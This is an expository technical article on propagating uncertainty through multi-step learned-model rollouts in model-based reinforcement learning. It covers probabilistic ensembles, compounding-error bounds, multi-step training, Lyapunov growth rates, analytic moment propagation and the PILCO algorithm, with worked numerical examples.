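# Uncertainty Propagation in Multi-Step Model Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning

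## Learned models, rollouts and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also uses its experience to fit a model that predicts what happens next in its environment, then practises or plans inside that model. This can reduce the number of real trials it needs, which take time and can damage hardware. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) matched the final performance of model-free methods, which learn from real experience alone, on several simulated control tasks. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times less data than one model-free method and 125 times less than another.

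An agent that uses a learned model depends on a function it fitted to limited data. To predict more than one step ahead, the model must repeatedly take its own prediction as its next input, so any error or uncertainty in one prediction carries into later ones. Uncertainty propagation means computing the uncertainty about the state at each step from the uncertainty at the step before.

### States, actions and imagined trajectories

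The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At time step t the environment is in a state s(t), typically a list of numbers such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot. The agent picks an action a(t), and the environment moves to a new state s(t+1) and returns a reward, a single number. The transition may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, which is what "Markov" means.

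A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be random. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, so long predictions are useful.

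A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state, or a probability distribution over it, from the current state and action. A rollout is the trajectory produced by repeatedly running the model on its own output. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the procedure as a loop. From a starting state, the policy picks an action, the model produces a next state and a reward, all of these are appended to the trajectory, and the loop repeats from the new state. The horizon is the number of passes through the loop. Many authors treat the reward as a known function of the state, so the model only has to learn to predict the next state.

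Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, sort the field by what it does with rollouts:

- Dyna-style methods, which take their name from a system that Richard Sutton described around 1990, use rollouts as extra training data for a model-free agent.
- Planning methods try out candidate action sequences in the model, and commonly carry out only the first action of the best one before planning again.
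- Analytic-gradient methods differentiate the return of a rollout through every step of the model and adjust the policy along that gradient.
- Value-expansion methods use a rollout to build a better training target for the agent's value estimates, so that imagined rewards replace part of what the agent would otherwise have to guess.

Model errors do harm in all four cases, and optimisation makes the harm worse. An agent that searches hard for high return in the model tends to find behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. This is called model exploitation.

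### Probabilistic ensembles

A model that outputs a single predicted state gives no indication of how far off that prediction may be. The most common remedy in this field is the probabilistic ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same task, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The idea comes from general machine learning, where Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argued for combining several networks that output whole distributions and are trained with a proper scoring rule, which rewards reporting the true probabilities. Chua and colleagues built their dynamics models this way.

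Each member takes in a state and an action and returns a mean μ and a variance σ², one pair for each number in the state. In Chua and colleagues' version the network predicts the change in the state rather than the new state itself. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, which for a single state dimension, leaving out constants, is

loss = (s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

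where s′ is the next state that actually occurred. Nobody ever tells the network what the variance is; the loss has its minimum where the variance matches the size of the errors. Suppose the squared error in some region averages 0.04. A network that outputs a variance of 0.04 there has an average loss of 1 + ln 0.04 = −2.22. One that outputs 0.01 is overconfident, and the first term punishes it: its loss is −0.61. One that outputs 0.16 is too cautious and ends up at −1.58. The variance output therefore takes up whatever the mean fails to explain. Ideally that is only the randomness of the environment, but it can include a poor fit as well.

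Chua and colleagues gave each ensemble member its own bootstrapped dataset so that the members would differ. They built each dataset by drawing N transitions at random with replacement from the N recorded, so each member sees some transitions more than once and misses about 37% of them. They found that five members were enough in all their experiments. Their example is a noisy sine curve with 2,000 training points and a gap in the middle of the data. The members' predictions agree near the data and tend to diverge away from it.

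The disagreement matters because a single network's variance output is unreliable outside the training data, where no term in the loss controls it. Chua and colleagues saw it sometimes collapse to zero and sometimes explode, so they clamped it between the lowest and highest values that occurred on the training data. Their comparison of model types on four simulated tasks supports the design. Probabilistic ensembles did best overall, followed by single probabilistic networks, then ensembles of networks that output only a point prediction, and last a single point-prediction network. The only exception to this ranking was the easiest task, cart-pole.

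### Splitting the variance

The two outputs of an ensemble line up with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as gusts of wind or slipping wheels, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data reduces it. If one picks a member at random and samples from its Gaussian, the variance of the result is exactly

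total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

and the usual reading is that the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part and the variance of the means the epistemic part.

Suppose two ensemble members receive the same state and action. Member A predicts a mean of 1.0 with variance 0.04, and member B predicts a mean of 1.4 with variance 0.08. The average of the variances is 0.06, which is the estimated noise. The means average 1.2 and each lies 0.2 away from that, so their variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance is 0.10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the noise alone. If the agent then collects much more data around this state, both means should settle near the true one and the variance between them should shrink towards zero, while the noise estimate of 0.06 stays the same if it was accurate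 to begin with.

The identity is the law of total variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied it to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, and gave a parallel split in terms of entropy. In the Bayesian version, the average is taken over all plausible settings of the weights. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that researchers typically estimate it from samples of such settings, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation to draw. An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation, with each member standing in for one sample.

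Five members are a small sample, though. If their means scatter normally, a variance computed from them has a typical error of about 70% of its true value. All five can also be wrong in the same direction, since they share an architecture and most of their data, and then their disagreement is small even though the error is large.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category. It is not randomness, and no amount of further data from the same source reduces it, but one observation of a different kind removes it. For example, a car whose policy never brakes hard can drive for another thousand hours without improving its model's predictions about hard braking, while a single hard-braking test on an empty road would improve them considerably. So "more data" has to mean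 data about the state and action in question. *Position* (2026), a position paper on predictive uncertainty, notes that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in many different ways. It also cites several experiments in which the aleatoric part of an entropy-based split was better than the epistemic part at flagging inputs unlike the training data, the reverse of what the textbook account predicts. Those results do not transfer directly to Gaussian dynamics models, but they are a reason to treat ensemble disagreement as an estimate that can fail.

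### Why several steps are harder than one

Everything so far concerns a single prediction from a known state. At the first step of a rollout, the agent knows its state exactly. From the second step on, the input is itself uncertain, so propagating uncertainty is a separate problem that would remain even with a perfect one-step model.

The network takes a single state as input, but after the first step the state is known only as a distribution. Computing the next distribution exactly means running every possible value of s(1) through the model, weighting each result by the probability of that value, and adding them all up. For a nonlinear model this integral generally has no closed form, as Chua and colleagues note, and the result need not be Gaussian even if every single prediction is. For example, when a pole stands almost upright, a small Gaussian uncertainty about its angle becomes, some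 steps later, two separate clusters, one for falling left and one for falling right. The mean of the two clusters is a pole still standing, which will not happen.

The dynamics also increase or decrease uncertainty from one step to the next. Suppose each step adds noise with variance 0.06, as in the two-member example, and the system doubles any deviation. The variance is 0.06 after one step and 4 × 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.30 after two, five times as much, even though the model is equally good at both steps.

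Process noise, the randomness in the environment's own dynamics, is independent at each step, so its effects often offset each other. Model error, however, recurs whenever the rollout passes through similar states, so the variance from these two sources shouldn't be added up in the same way at each step. For the same reason, anyone using a method that samples from an ensemble, such as Chua and colleagues' trajectory sampling, must choose whether a rollout uses one member throughout or switches between members.

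One-step tests reveal little of this because they usually compare predictions with held-out real transitions, which all start from states the real system visited. In a rollout, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, and within a few steps these may lie where the agent has no data. Researchers call the resulting growth of error along a rollout compounding error.

### Two things to want from a rollout

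"Propagating uncertainty correctly" can mean two different things, and a method that does well at one may do badly at the other.

One goal is to generate data distributed like the environment's. If the model and the real system each ran a thousand times from the same start under the same policy, their endpoints should have the same distribution. A Dyna-style agent needs this because it learns from rollouts as if they were real experience. The spread of the rollouts should therefore come only from the environment's own randomness. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) take this as their aim in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that sampling from ensemble members adds the model's own uncertainty to the environment's noise, so the rollouts spread too widely and data from later steps become unfit for training a policy. An agent trained on such data learns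 to act in a noisier environment than the real one.

The other goal is to forecast where the real system will be, with an honest account of the uncertainty. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot will stay clear of a wall has one real robot and an imperfect model of it, so ignorance matters as much as noise. If the ensemble members disagree about where the robot will end up, the forecast should be wide enough to cover their disagreement. The forecast is judged by its calibration, meaning that a 68% interval should contain the truth 68% of the time.

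With a perfect model the two goals coincide, because there is no epistemic uncertainty. With an imperfect model they conflict. Removing epistemic variance may produce excellent training data but a forecast that is much too confident. Keeping it may produce a well-calibrated forecast, but one made up of trajectories that, taken together, no single environment would produce.

### A random walk to calculate with

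A system simple enough to work out by hand makes the difference concrete. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate their 2025 paper with a one-dimensional random walk in which the state moves at each step by the action plus a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. They trained an ensemble of five very small networks on it and compared 100-step rollouts of the model with the real thing. Without the action, the true system is

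S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.01 W

where W is a fresh standard normal number at every step. In place of trained networks, suppose five ensemble members that all have the noise exactly right and err only in the mean. Member e predicts S(t) + b(e), plus the same noise, where b(e) is a small constant drift that the true system does not have. The drifts have a standard deviation of 0.005 around the true value of zero, and the horizon is 100 steps. Constant drifts are a simplification, since the errors of a real network change from state to state, but they isolate the kind of mistake that repeats itself.

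For a single step, the aleatoric variance is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the epistemic variance is 0.005² = 0.000025. The total is 0.000125, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0112. The ensemble's one-step forecast is thus only 12% wider than the true spread of 0.01, and a one-step test could easily miss the difference.

The variances of independent noise add, so after 100 steps the true variance is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Rollouts that imitate the environment should end with this spread. A forecast based only on the five members has to be wider to account for not knowing which member's drift is closest to the truth. How much wider depends on whether the drift errors accumulate or cancel over the 100 steps.

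## How one-step errors grow along a rollout

In the random walk, nothing corrects a wrong drift. An ensemble member with a drift of 0.005 moves another 0.005 away from the truth at every step, and after 100 steps it is on average 0.5 away, five times the standard deviation of the real system. In most environments, the distance between a rollout and reality depends both on the new error at each step and on how the dynamics change the error that is already there. A pendulum with friction shrinks this error, because the pendulum comes to rest at the same place wherever it starts, while a pole balanced on its end enlarges it.

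### A bound on the error

Let f be the environment's true next-state function and g the learned model. For simplicity, neither is random. Both start from the same state and receive the same sequence of actions. After k steps the real system is in state s(k), the rollout is in state z(k), and d(k) is the distance between them, so d(0) = 0. The derivation needs two assumptions:

- At every state the rollout visits, the model's one-step error is at most e, so |g(z) − f(z)| ≤ e.
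- One step of the environment multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|. The smallest L for which this holds everywhere is the Lipschitz constant of f.

To get from d(k) to d(k+1), compare both trajectories with a third point, f(z(k)), which is where the real environment would go from the imagined state. By the triangle inequality,

d(k+1) = |g(z(k)) − f(s(k))| ≤ |g(z(k)) − f(z(k))| + |f(z(k)) − f(s(k))| ≤ e + L d(k)

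The e is the new error and L d(k) is the old error after the environment has stretched or shrunk it. Starting from zero, d(1) ≤ e, d(2) ≤ e + Le, d(3) ≤ e + Le + L²e, and in general

d(k) ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The sum is k when L = 1 and (L^k − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, prove it in the same way. With the drift error from the random walk, e = 0.005, the bound comes to:

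| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.092 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 13 |

After ten steps the three systems are hard to tell apart. After 100 steps the systems with the smallest and largest L differ by a factor of about 130, even though their one-step error is the same. When L is below 1, the bound does not exceed e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here, for any rollout length.

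Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for random environments. They measure the error between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They chose it because the common alternatives ignore how far apart the predictions are. If the environment adds or subtracts 1.0 at random and the model adds or subtracts 1.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, as it would be for a model that adds or subtracts 50. The Wasserstein distance for the first model is 0.1.

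Their L is the smaller of the environment's and the model's Lipschitz constants, because the proof works equally well if the third point is g(s(k)) instead of f(z(k)). A smooth model therefore limits the growth of its own errors. But a smooth function can't follow a steep one closely, so forcing the model to be smooth may increase e. Asadi and colleagues nevertheless found benefits from controlling the Lipschitz constant of neural-network models. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) add layer normalisation to their dynamics model, which rescales the signals inside the network and so limits how strongly the output can react to an unusual input. Together with a rule that cuts off uncertain rollouts, this let them train on rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

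### Why the bound is a worst case

The bound assumes that every step has the largest one-step error and the largest stretching, and that all errors push in the same direction. A constant drift meets these conditions, so the random walk's error reaches exactly the 0.5 in the table. Asadi and colleagues proved more generally that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the system. But if the errors in the random walk had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to 0.005 × √100 = 0.05.

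The constant L also describes only a single step, and a system can stretch errors for one step and still shrink them in the long run. One example is the system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t). An error in y passes into x before it dies out, so the Lipschitz constant is about 1.2 and the bound grows exponentially, but the actual error never exceeds about 5.3 times the one-step error.

In one respect the bound is less cautious than it looks, because e has to hold at the states the rollout visits, where the error may be much larger than on held-out real data. L can also be very large when contact is involved. A foot that just touches the ground and one that just misses it start in almost the same state but move quite differently an instant later. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact-heavy tasks among those where compounding error is most severe.

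### What drives growth in practice

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured which properties of a system and a model make errors compound. They mainly used a linear system with three state variables, one action and a little noise, whose poles they could set. Poles are the factors by which a disturbance eventually shrinks or grows at each step, and the system is stable if they are all below 1 in size. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 100 trajectories, then rolled them out on 100 new trajectories using the recorded actions and measured the squared error at each step. They repeated this on a simulated cart-pole, robot arm and quadrotor, and on recordings from two real robots, a 27-gram quadrotor and a four-legged Unitree A1.

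The system's poles had the largest effect on prediction error. Predictions quickly got worse as the poles approached 1, and beyond 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. In clearly stable systems the error didn't compound and soon leveled off, as the bound for L < 1 would suggest. Poles of 0.25 and below gave nearly the same error curves.

Several other suspects had much less effect on the rate of growth:

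- More process noise raised the error level but did not make the predictions diverge faster.
- Going from 3 to 81 state variables did not speed up growth, provided that Lambert and colleagues kept the size of the dynamics matrix fixed. Without that precaution the larger systems became less stable and the errors grew rapidly.
- Smaller or larger networks, and more training trajectories beyond the first ten, made little difference on the linear system. On the simulated robots the model type could matter, but the best type changed from robot to robot.

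In their linear experiments, Lambert and colleagues drew new random matrices for every trajectory, so no single network could learn them all exactly. When they removed the effect of the actions, one source of this randomness, the error fell about a hundredfold. On these systems, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural network. So the error levels off in the stable cases partly because the true state stays near zero, and a useless model can have a flat error curve. Lambert and colleagues note that on most of their systems, the error levels off only once the predictions are already too poor for control.

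They also tried the Lorenz system, a chaotic, noise-free set of three equations in which tiny differences between trajectories grow exponentially. The prediction error still stayed bounded, because the true and predicted trajectories both stay in a limited region. In any bounded system, exponential error growth has to end once the error is as large as the region.

### Fixed actions and policies that react

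These tests use recorded actions, which don't depend on the model's predictions. In a rollout, the policy chooses its action from the imagined state, so an error in the state changes the action too. The changed action can reduce or increase the error.

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, show that long rollouts can stay accurate on the cart-pole task, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They trained small networks as dynamics models on 20,000 transitions from a random policy. With a fixed action sequence, even the best model drifted away from the true trajectory within a few hundred steps. With a policy that chose actions from the model's predicted states, all the models stayed close to the true trajectory except one trained for a single pass through the data.

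The bound helps explain this. Under fixed actions, a pole near upright tips further at every step, so L is above 1. A good balancing policy pushes the pole back, so the environment and policy together may have an L below 1. This corresponds to the difference between 13 and 0.10 in the table above. Under this policy, the real and imagined poles both end up near upright, and therefore near each other.

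Wissmann and colleagues then estimated the value of states from rollouts of 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. The typical error was 3.9 on a scale where the highest possible value is 100, compared with 26.1 for a standard model-free method.

Lambert and colleagues found the opposite. When they let the controllers recompute their actions from the predicted states, the error rose about tenfold on all three simulated robots, including a cart-pole. Neither paper explains the disagreement, but the experiments differ in two obvious ways. Lambert and colleagues drew their controllers' settings at random, and their cart-pole has noise in every state variable, whereas the standard one is noise-free. Feedback helps if the policy steers different states towards the same place. A half-trained policy may not do that, and some tasks have no such place. In the random walk, an action that doesn't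 depend on the state leaves the drift unchanged. So the earlier cart-pole result shows that long rollouts can be accurate, but it comes from one small task whose aim is to return to a fixed point.

### Training over several steps

One way to deal with growth is to keep rollouts short, which is the approach of *MBPO*, a Dyna-style algorithm whose return bound appears in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The alternative is to change how the model learns. Ordinary training scores each prediction from a recorded state, which researchers call one-step training or teacher forcing. A multi-step loss rolls the model out for h steps and scores every prediction on the way:

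loss = α₁ |z(1) − s(1)|² + α₂ |z(2) − s(2)|² + … + αₕ |z(h) − s(h)|²

Here the weights α add up to 1, and each z comes from feeding the previous one back into the model. In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), the gradient flows back through all h uses of the network, so the optimiser can reduce a late error by changing how the model treats an early one. Older methods added predicted states to the training data as inputs but did not pass gradients back through the steps that produced them.

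Benechehab and colleagues give a small example in which a state shrinks by an unknown factor θ at each step and the agent observes it with noise of variance σ². Starting from a known state s, the one-step estimate of θ is the first observation divided by s, with variance σ²/s². The estimate from the second step alone is the square root of the ratio of the second observation to s. When the noise is small, its variance is about σ²/(4θ²s²), which is lower than the one-step variance whenever θ exceeds one half. With θ = 0.78, the variance is 2.4 times smaller. But the square root introduces a bias, which becomes large with more noise. Weighting both steps equally kept most of the variance reduction without a noticeable bias.

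On Benechehab and colleagues' larger tasks, multi-step training also helped most with noisy observations, while one-step models remained hard to beat without noise. Two earlier groups had found gains only for horizons of about two to five steps. Benechehab and colleagues attribute this to those groups weighting every step equally, which let the large errors at distant steps dominate the loss.

### Predicting the whole sequence at once

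Another approach avoids feeding predicted states back into the model. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train a separate function for each horizon. The function for step 5, for example, takes the real starting state and five actions and predicts the state after the fifth. The policy uses the intermediate predictions only to choose its next action, so an error in one can still lead to a different action.

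They also bound the error in the total reward over H steps. With a one-step model, an early error counts again at every later step, and the main term grows with H(H − 1)/2. With the multi-step model, it grows with H − 1. For H = 8, the horizon in their experiments, these factors are 28 and 7. The advantage holds only if direct prediction doesn't get much worse as the horizon grows. There is a real risk that it will, because the function for step 8 has to cover 256 action sequences even with only two actions. On three simple control tasks, agents trained with the multi-step model did as well as or better than those trained with a one-step model.

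Song and colleagues do the same with a single network, which takes in a compressed state and a sequence, or chunk, of actions and predicts all the future states in one pass. The policy also produces its actions in chunks, although the robot carries out only the first action before the policy chooses again. On simulated humanoid tasks, the chunk model's error grew with the number of steps, but much more slowly than a one-step model's. Performance was best with chunks of two or four steps and fell at five, so predicting directly keeps errors from feeding into later predictions, but distant states are still hard to predict.

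A diffusion model also avoids the loop, because it generates an entire future sequence at once. This is probably part of the reason the diffusion model had smaller compounding errors than the one-step models in the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026). Agents with one-step models performed clearly worse as the horizon grew from one step to five.

A model can also keep the loop but run it in a compressed representation that leaves out irrelevant detail. *SkyJEPA* (2026) compares such a model with one that predicts the state directly, for quadrotor flight. Around step 30, each further step added about 0.06 to the compressed model's error and about 0.14 to the direct model's.

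### A test on a four-legged robot

Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model is a recurrent network that simulates the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. It takes in the last 32 states and commands and trains on its own predictions over 8 steps. They say this training gives better long rollouts than teacher forcing. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model, checked that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the original exactly, and then tested the claim on the ten simulated 20-second episodes published with the code.

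Singh trained both versions on five different splits of the data, so that each episode was held out once, with three random seeds per method and split. He then ran them for 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, on the held-out episodes and fixed the rule for judging the result beforehand. At 368 steps rollout training won on all ten episodes (p = 0.002), and the error of teacher forcing was 5.9 times as large on the original code's own measure. On a second measure, the average error relative to the normal variation of each state variable, the ratios were:

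| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forcing error ÷ rollout-training error | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

At one step the order reverses, and teacher forcing is about 10% better. This reversal is less certain than the long-horizon result. Singh's earlier paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), reports that it was clear across 300 short stretches of data but appeared in only six of the ten episodes. From step 29 on, the teacher-forced model did worse than a forecast that holds the last state constant.

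After two seconds, the teacher-forced model's joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees and the rollout-trained model's by 3.4 degrees. Their position errors were 0.84 and 0.51 metres, respectively, over 1.5 metres of travel. Assuming that the robot keeps its last velocity gave an error of 0.45 metres, so even the better model did not yet predict position well.

The experiment used only 0.13% as much training data as the original authors report, all from one gait on flat ground. The reversal also appeared in every pair of models when Singh replaced the recurrent network with a plain feedforward network or a Transformer. It did not appear with a recurrent state-space model, where teacher forcing was no worse at 100 steps.

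Singh first tested the claim at 8 steps and declared it confirmed, then withdrew the result because the two methods barely differed at that length. A developer who chooses between models by their one-step error can even pick the one that is worse over a long rollout. Among 57 trained models, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps (rank correlation −0.50).

### Measuring growth directly

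Singh also measured how strongly each model amplifies its own errors. He started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, gave both the same joint commands, and recorded how fast the gap between them grew or shrank. The average exponential rate is the finite-time leading Lyapunov exponent. Small errors grow if it is positive and die out if it is negative. The exponent plays a similar role to L in the bound, but it is an average over a trajectory, while L is the worst case.

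| Steps predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

With one-step training, the exponential growth rate is +0.61 per second, so a small gap becomes 3.4 times as large in two seconds, or 100 steps, the rollout length that Robotic World Model uses to train policies. With rollout training, the rate is −0.43 per second, and the gap shrinks to 42% of its size over the same period. The likely reason is that in one-step training the network's input is always a recorded state. In rollout training the input contains the network's own mistakes, but the target is still the true state, so damping those mistakes lowers the loss.

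A model with a low growth rate can still be inaccurate, because the rate measures only how existing errors grow or shrink and omits new ones. A model that always returned the same pose would have a strongly negative rate. In the random walk, a member with a constant drift has a rate of exactly zero, but its error grows with every step. Of the 17 models in Singh's main collection that did worse at 100 steps than holding the last state, 15 had a rate of zero or below. The checkpoint that the original authors released had low errors despite a rate of +0.70, although it may have trained on the same episodes.

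A positive growth rate can also be correct, because nearby states in an unstable or chaotic system do move apart, and a model that pulls them together misrepresents the system. In Singh's main tests, prediction error eight steps ahead on held-out episodes was at least as dependable as the growth rate for choosing among models, though better predictions did not reliably produce policies that could walk.

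## Propagating a mean and a variance

The bounds on compounding error describe how far one wrong model's predictions can drift from the truth. A forecast also needs a distribution over possible states at each step. The analytic approach keeps only the state's mean and variance, and calculates each pair from the previous one without random sampling.

Hold the policy fixed, so that the next state s′ depends only on the current state s. If p(s) is the density of the current state, the density of the next one is

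p(s′) = ∫ p(s′ | s) p(s) ds

The dynamics model supplies p(s′ | s) as a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and variance σ²(s), so the integral blends infinitely many Gaussians, one for each possible current state. If μ(s) is a straight line and σ² is constant, the blend is again a Gaussian. For a curved function such as a neural network, s sits inside the exponential by way of μ(s) and σ²(s), which is why the integral generally has no closed form. Its mean and variance are simpler:

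mean of s′ = average of μ(s)

variance of s′ = average of σ²(s) + variance of μ(s)

Both averages are taken over p(s). The same identity splits an ensemble's variance, with ensemble members in place of possible states. The analytic methods compute or approximate the mean and variance, replace the true distribution with a Gaussian that has those values, and repeat for the next step.

### Three approximations

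Linearisation replaces the model by its tangent at the mean m of the current state. In one dimension, if J is the slope at m and V is the variance of the current state, then

new mean = μ(m), new variance = J²V + σ²(m)

With several state variables, J is the matrix of partial derivatives, V is the covariance matrix, and the first term becomes J V Jᵀ. For the earlier system that doubles every deviation, J = 2, so the variance grows by a factor of J² = 4. Linearisation needs little computation, but it uses the model's slope at a single point.

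The unscented transform, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, leaves the model unchanged and approximates the current state distribution with a few weighted points that have the same mean and variance. It runs each point through the model and takes the weighted mean and variance of the outputs. In one dimension, for a state with mean m and variance V, a common choice is the point m with weight 2/3 and the points m ± √(3V) with weight 1/6 each. With n state variables, the method uses 2n + 1 points and needs no derivatives.

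Moment matching computes the mean and variance of the next state exactly, which is possible only for some kinds of model.

A one-metre pendulum arm shows how the three differ. Its angle from upright has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees), and the task is to predict the height of its tip, which is the cosine of the angle.

| Method | Mean height (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
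|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | 1.000 | 0 |
| Unscented transform | 0.883 | 0.166 |
| Exact moments | 0.882 | 0.156 |

The cosine has zero slope at its peak, so linearising there gives a height with no uncertainty. The unscented transform comes close to the exact mean and variance with three evaluations of the cosine. Even a Gaussian with the exact mean and variance is the wrong distribution, though, because it puts 23% of its probability above one metre, the tip's maximum height.

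### Exact moments for a Gaussian process

The model for which researchers first worked out exact moment matching over many steps is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. The values of such a random function at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel k sets how strongly two of them vary together. With the usual squared-exponential kernel, nearby inputs have almost equal outputs, and the tie weakens over a distance called the length scale, ℓ. After conditioning on n data points, the mean prediction at an input x is

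μ(x) = β₁ k(x₁, x) + … + βₙ k(xₙ, x)

which is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. The variance of the function is small near the data and grows away from it, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. The noise has a separate variance.

Each bump has the shape of a Gaussian, and the integral of a product of two Gaussians has a closed form. If the input has mean m and variance V, and α² is the height of the kernel, the average of bump i is

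qᵢ = α² · ℓ / √(ℓ² + V) · exp( −(xᵢ − m)² / (2(ℓ² + V)) )

and the new mean is β₁q₁ + … + βₙqₙ. Uncertainty about the input therefore lowers and widens every bump. With V = 3ℓ², for example, each is half as high and twice as wide. The variance takes the same kind of integral for every pair of bumps, so it requires an n × n table of numbers.

This method began in forecasting. Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues first approximated the moments in *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, using a Taylor expansion of the mean and variance functions. Quiñonero Candela, Girard and colleagues derived the exact expressions in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Bayesian Kernel Models*. Girard and colleagues compared both with random sampling on the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic benchmark, up to 100 steps ahead. The exact moments did better than the Taylor version, and their error bars enclosed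 the sampled trajectories. On a simulated chemical process, they also tried the naive approach of feeding back only the mean prediction, which gave unrealistically small error bars ten steps ahead.

No mean and variance make a Gaussian fit well when the true distribution has two peaks, as for the pole that can fall to either side. Suppose the state ends up near −1 or near +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 1.01. A Gaussian with these moments puts 38% of its probability within 0.5 of zero, where the true state almost never is. The unscented transform has the same weakness, since it also passes on only a mean and a variance. Linearisation usually follows one of the peaks instead.

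### PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, turned moment matching into a way of learning controllers. The name stands for probabilistic inference for learning control, and the algorithm is a loop:

1. Apply random actions to the system and record the transitions.
2. Fit one Gaussian process per state variable to predict the change in that variable.
3. Start from a Gaussian over initial states. At each step, compute a Gaussian over the policy's action, join it to the state, and use moment matching to get a Gaussian over the next state.
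4. Add up the expected cost of all steps and differentiate the total with respect to the policy's parameters.
5. Adjust the parameters until the cost stops falling, run the new policy once on the system, add the new data, and return to step 2.

Step 4 works because each mean and variance is an explicit function of the previous pair and the policy's parameters. The chain rule then gives the gradient without sampling noise, so the policy can have many parameters.

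The cost is near 0 when the state is at the target and levels off at 1 far away. Far from the target, a wide predicted distribution has a lower expected cost than a narrow one because its tail may reach the target. The optimiser therefore favours regions where the model is uncertain, which produces exploration without any special rule. Near the target, a narrow distribution has the lower expected cost, so the optimiser favours regions where the model is more certain.

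| Task | State variables | Policy parameters | Trials | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 4 | 305 | 10 or fewer | about 20 s |
| Cart with double pendulum | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle (simulated) | 12 | 28 | about 20 | 20–30 s |

PILCO learned to swing up and balance the pole on a physical cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of interaction. In Deisenroth and Rasmussen's comparison, seven earlier algorithms each needed at least ten times as much experience, even though two of them only had to balance a pole that was already upright.

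The propagated uncertainty was essential to this. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) reports that the same algorithm solved the simulated cart-pole task in 95% of cases with the full Gaussian process, but never with only its mean function. Early data from random actions contain no states near the target, so a model without uncertainty extrapolates with full confidence, and its predictions there have little to do with the real system.

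They also tested linearisation inside PILCO. It was 5 to 10 times faster per step than moment matching, but succeeded in only about 83% of cart-pole tests and 80% of double-pendulum tests, compared with about 95% on both for moment matching. They attribute the gap to linearisation underestimating the variance, which makes the optimiser get stuck in poor local solutions.

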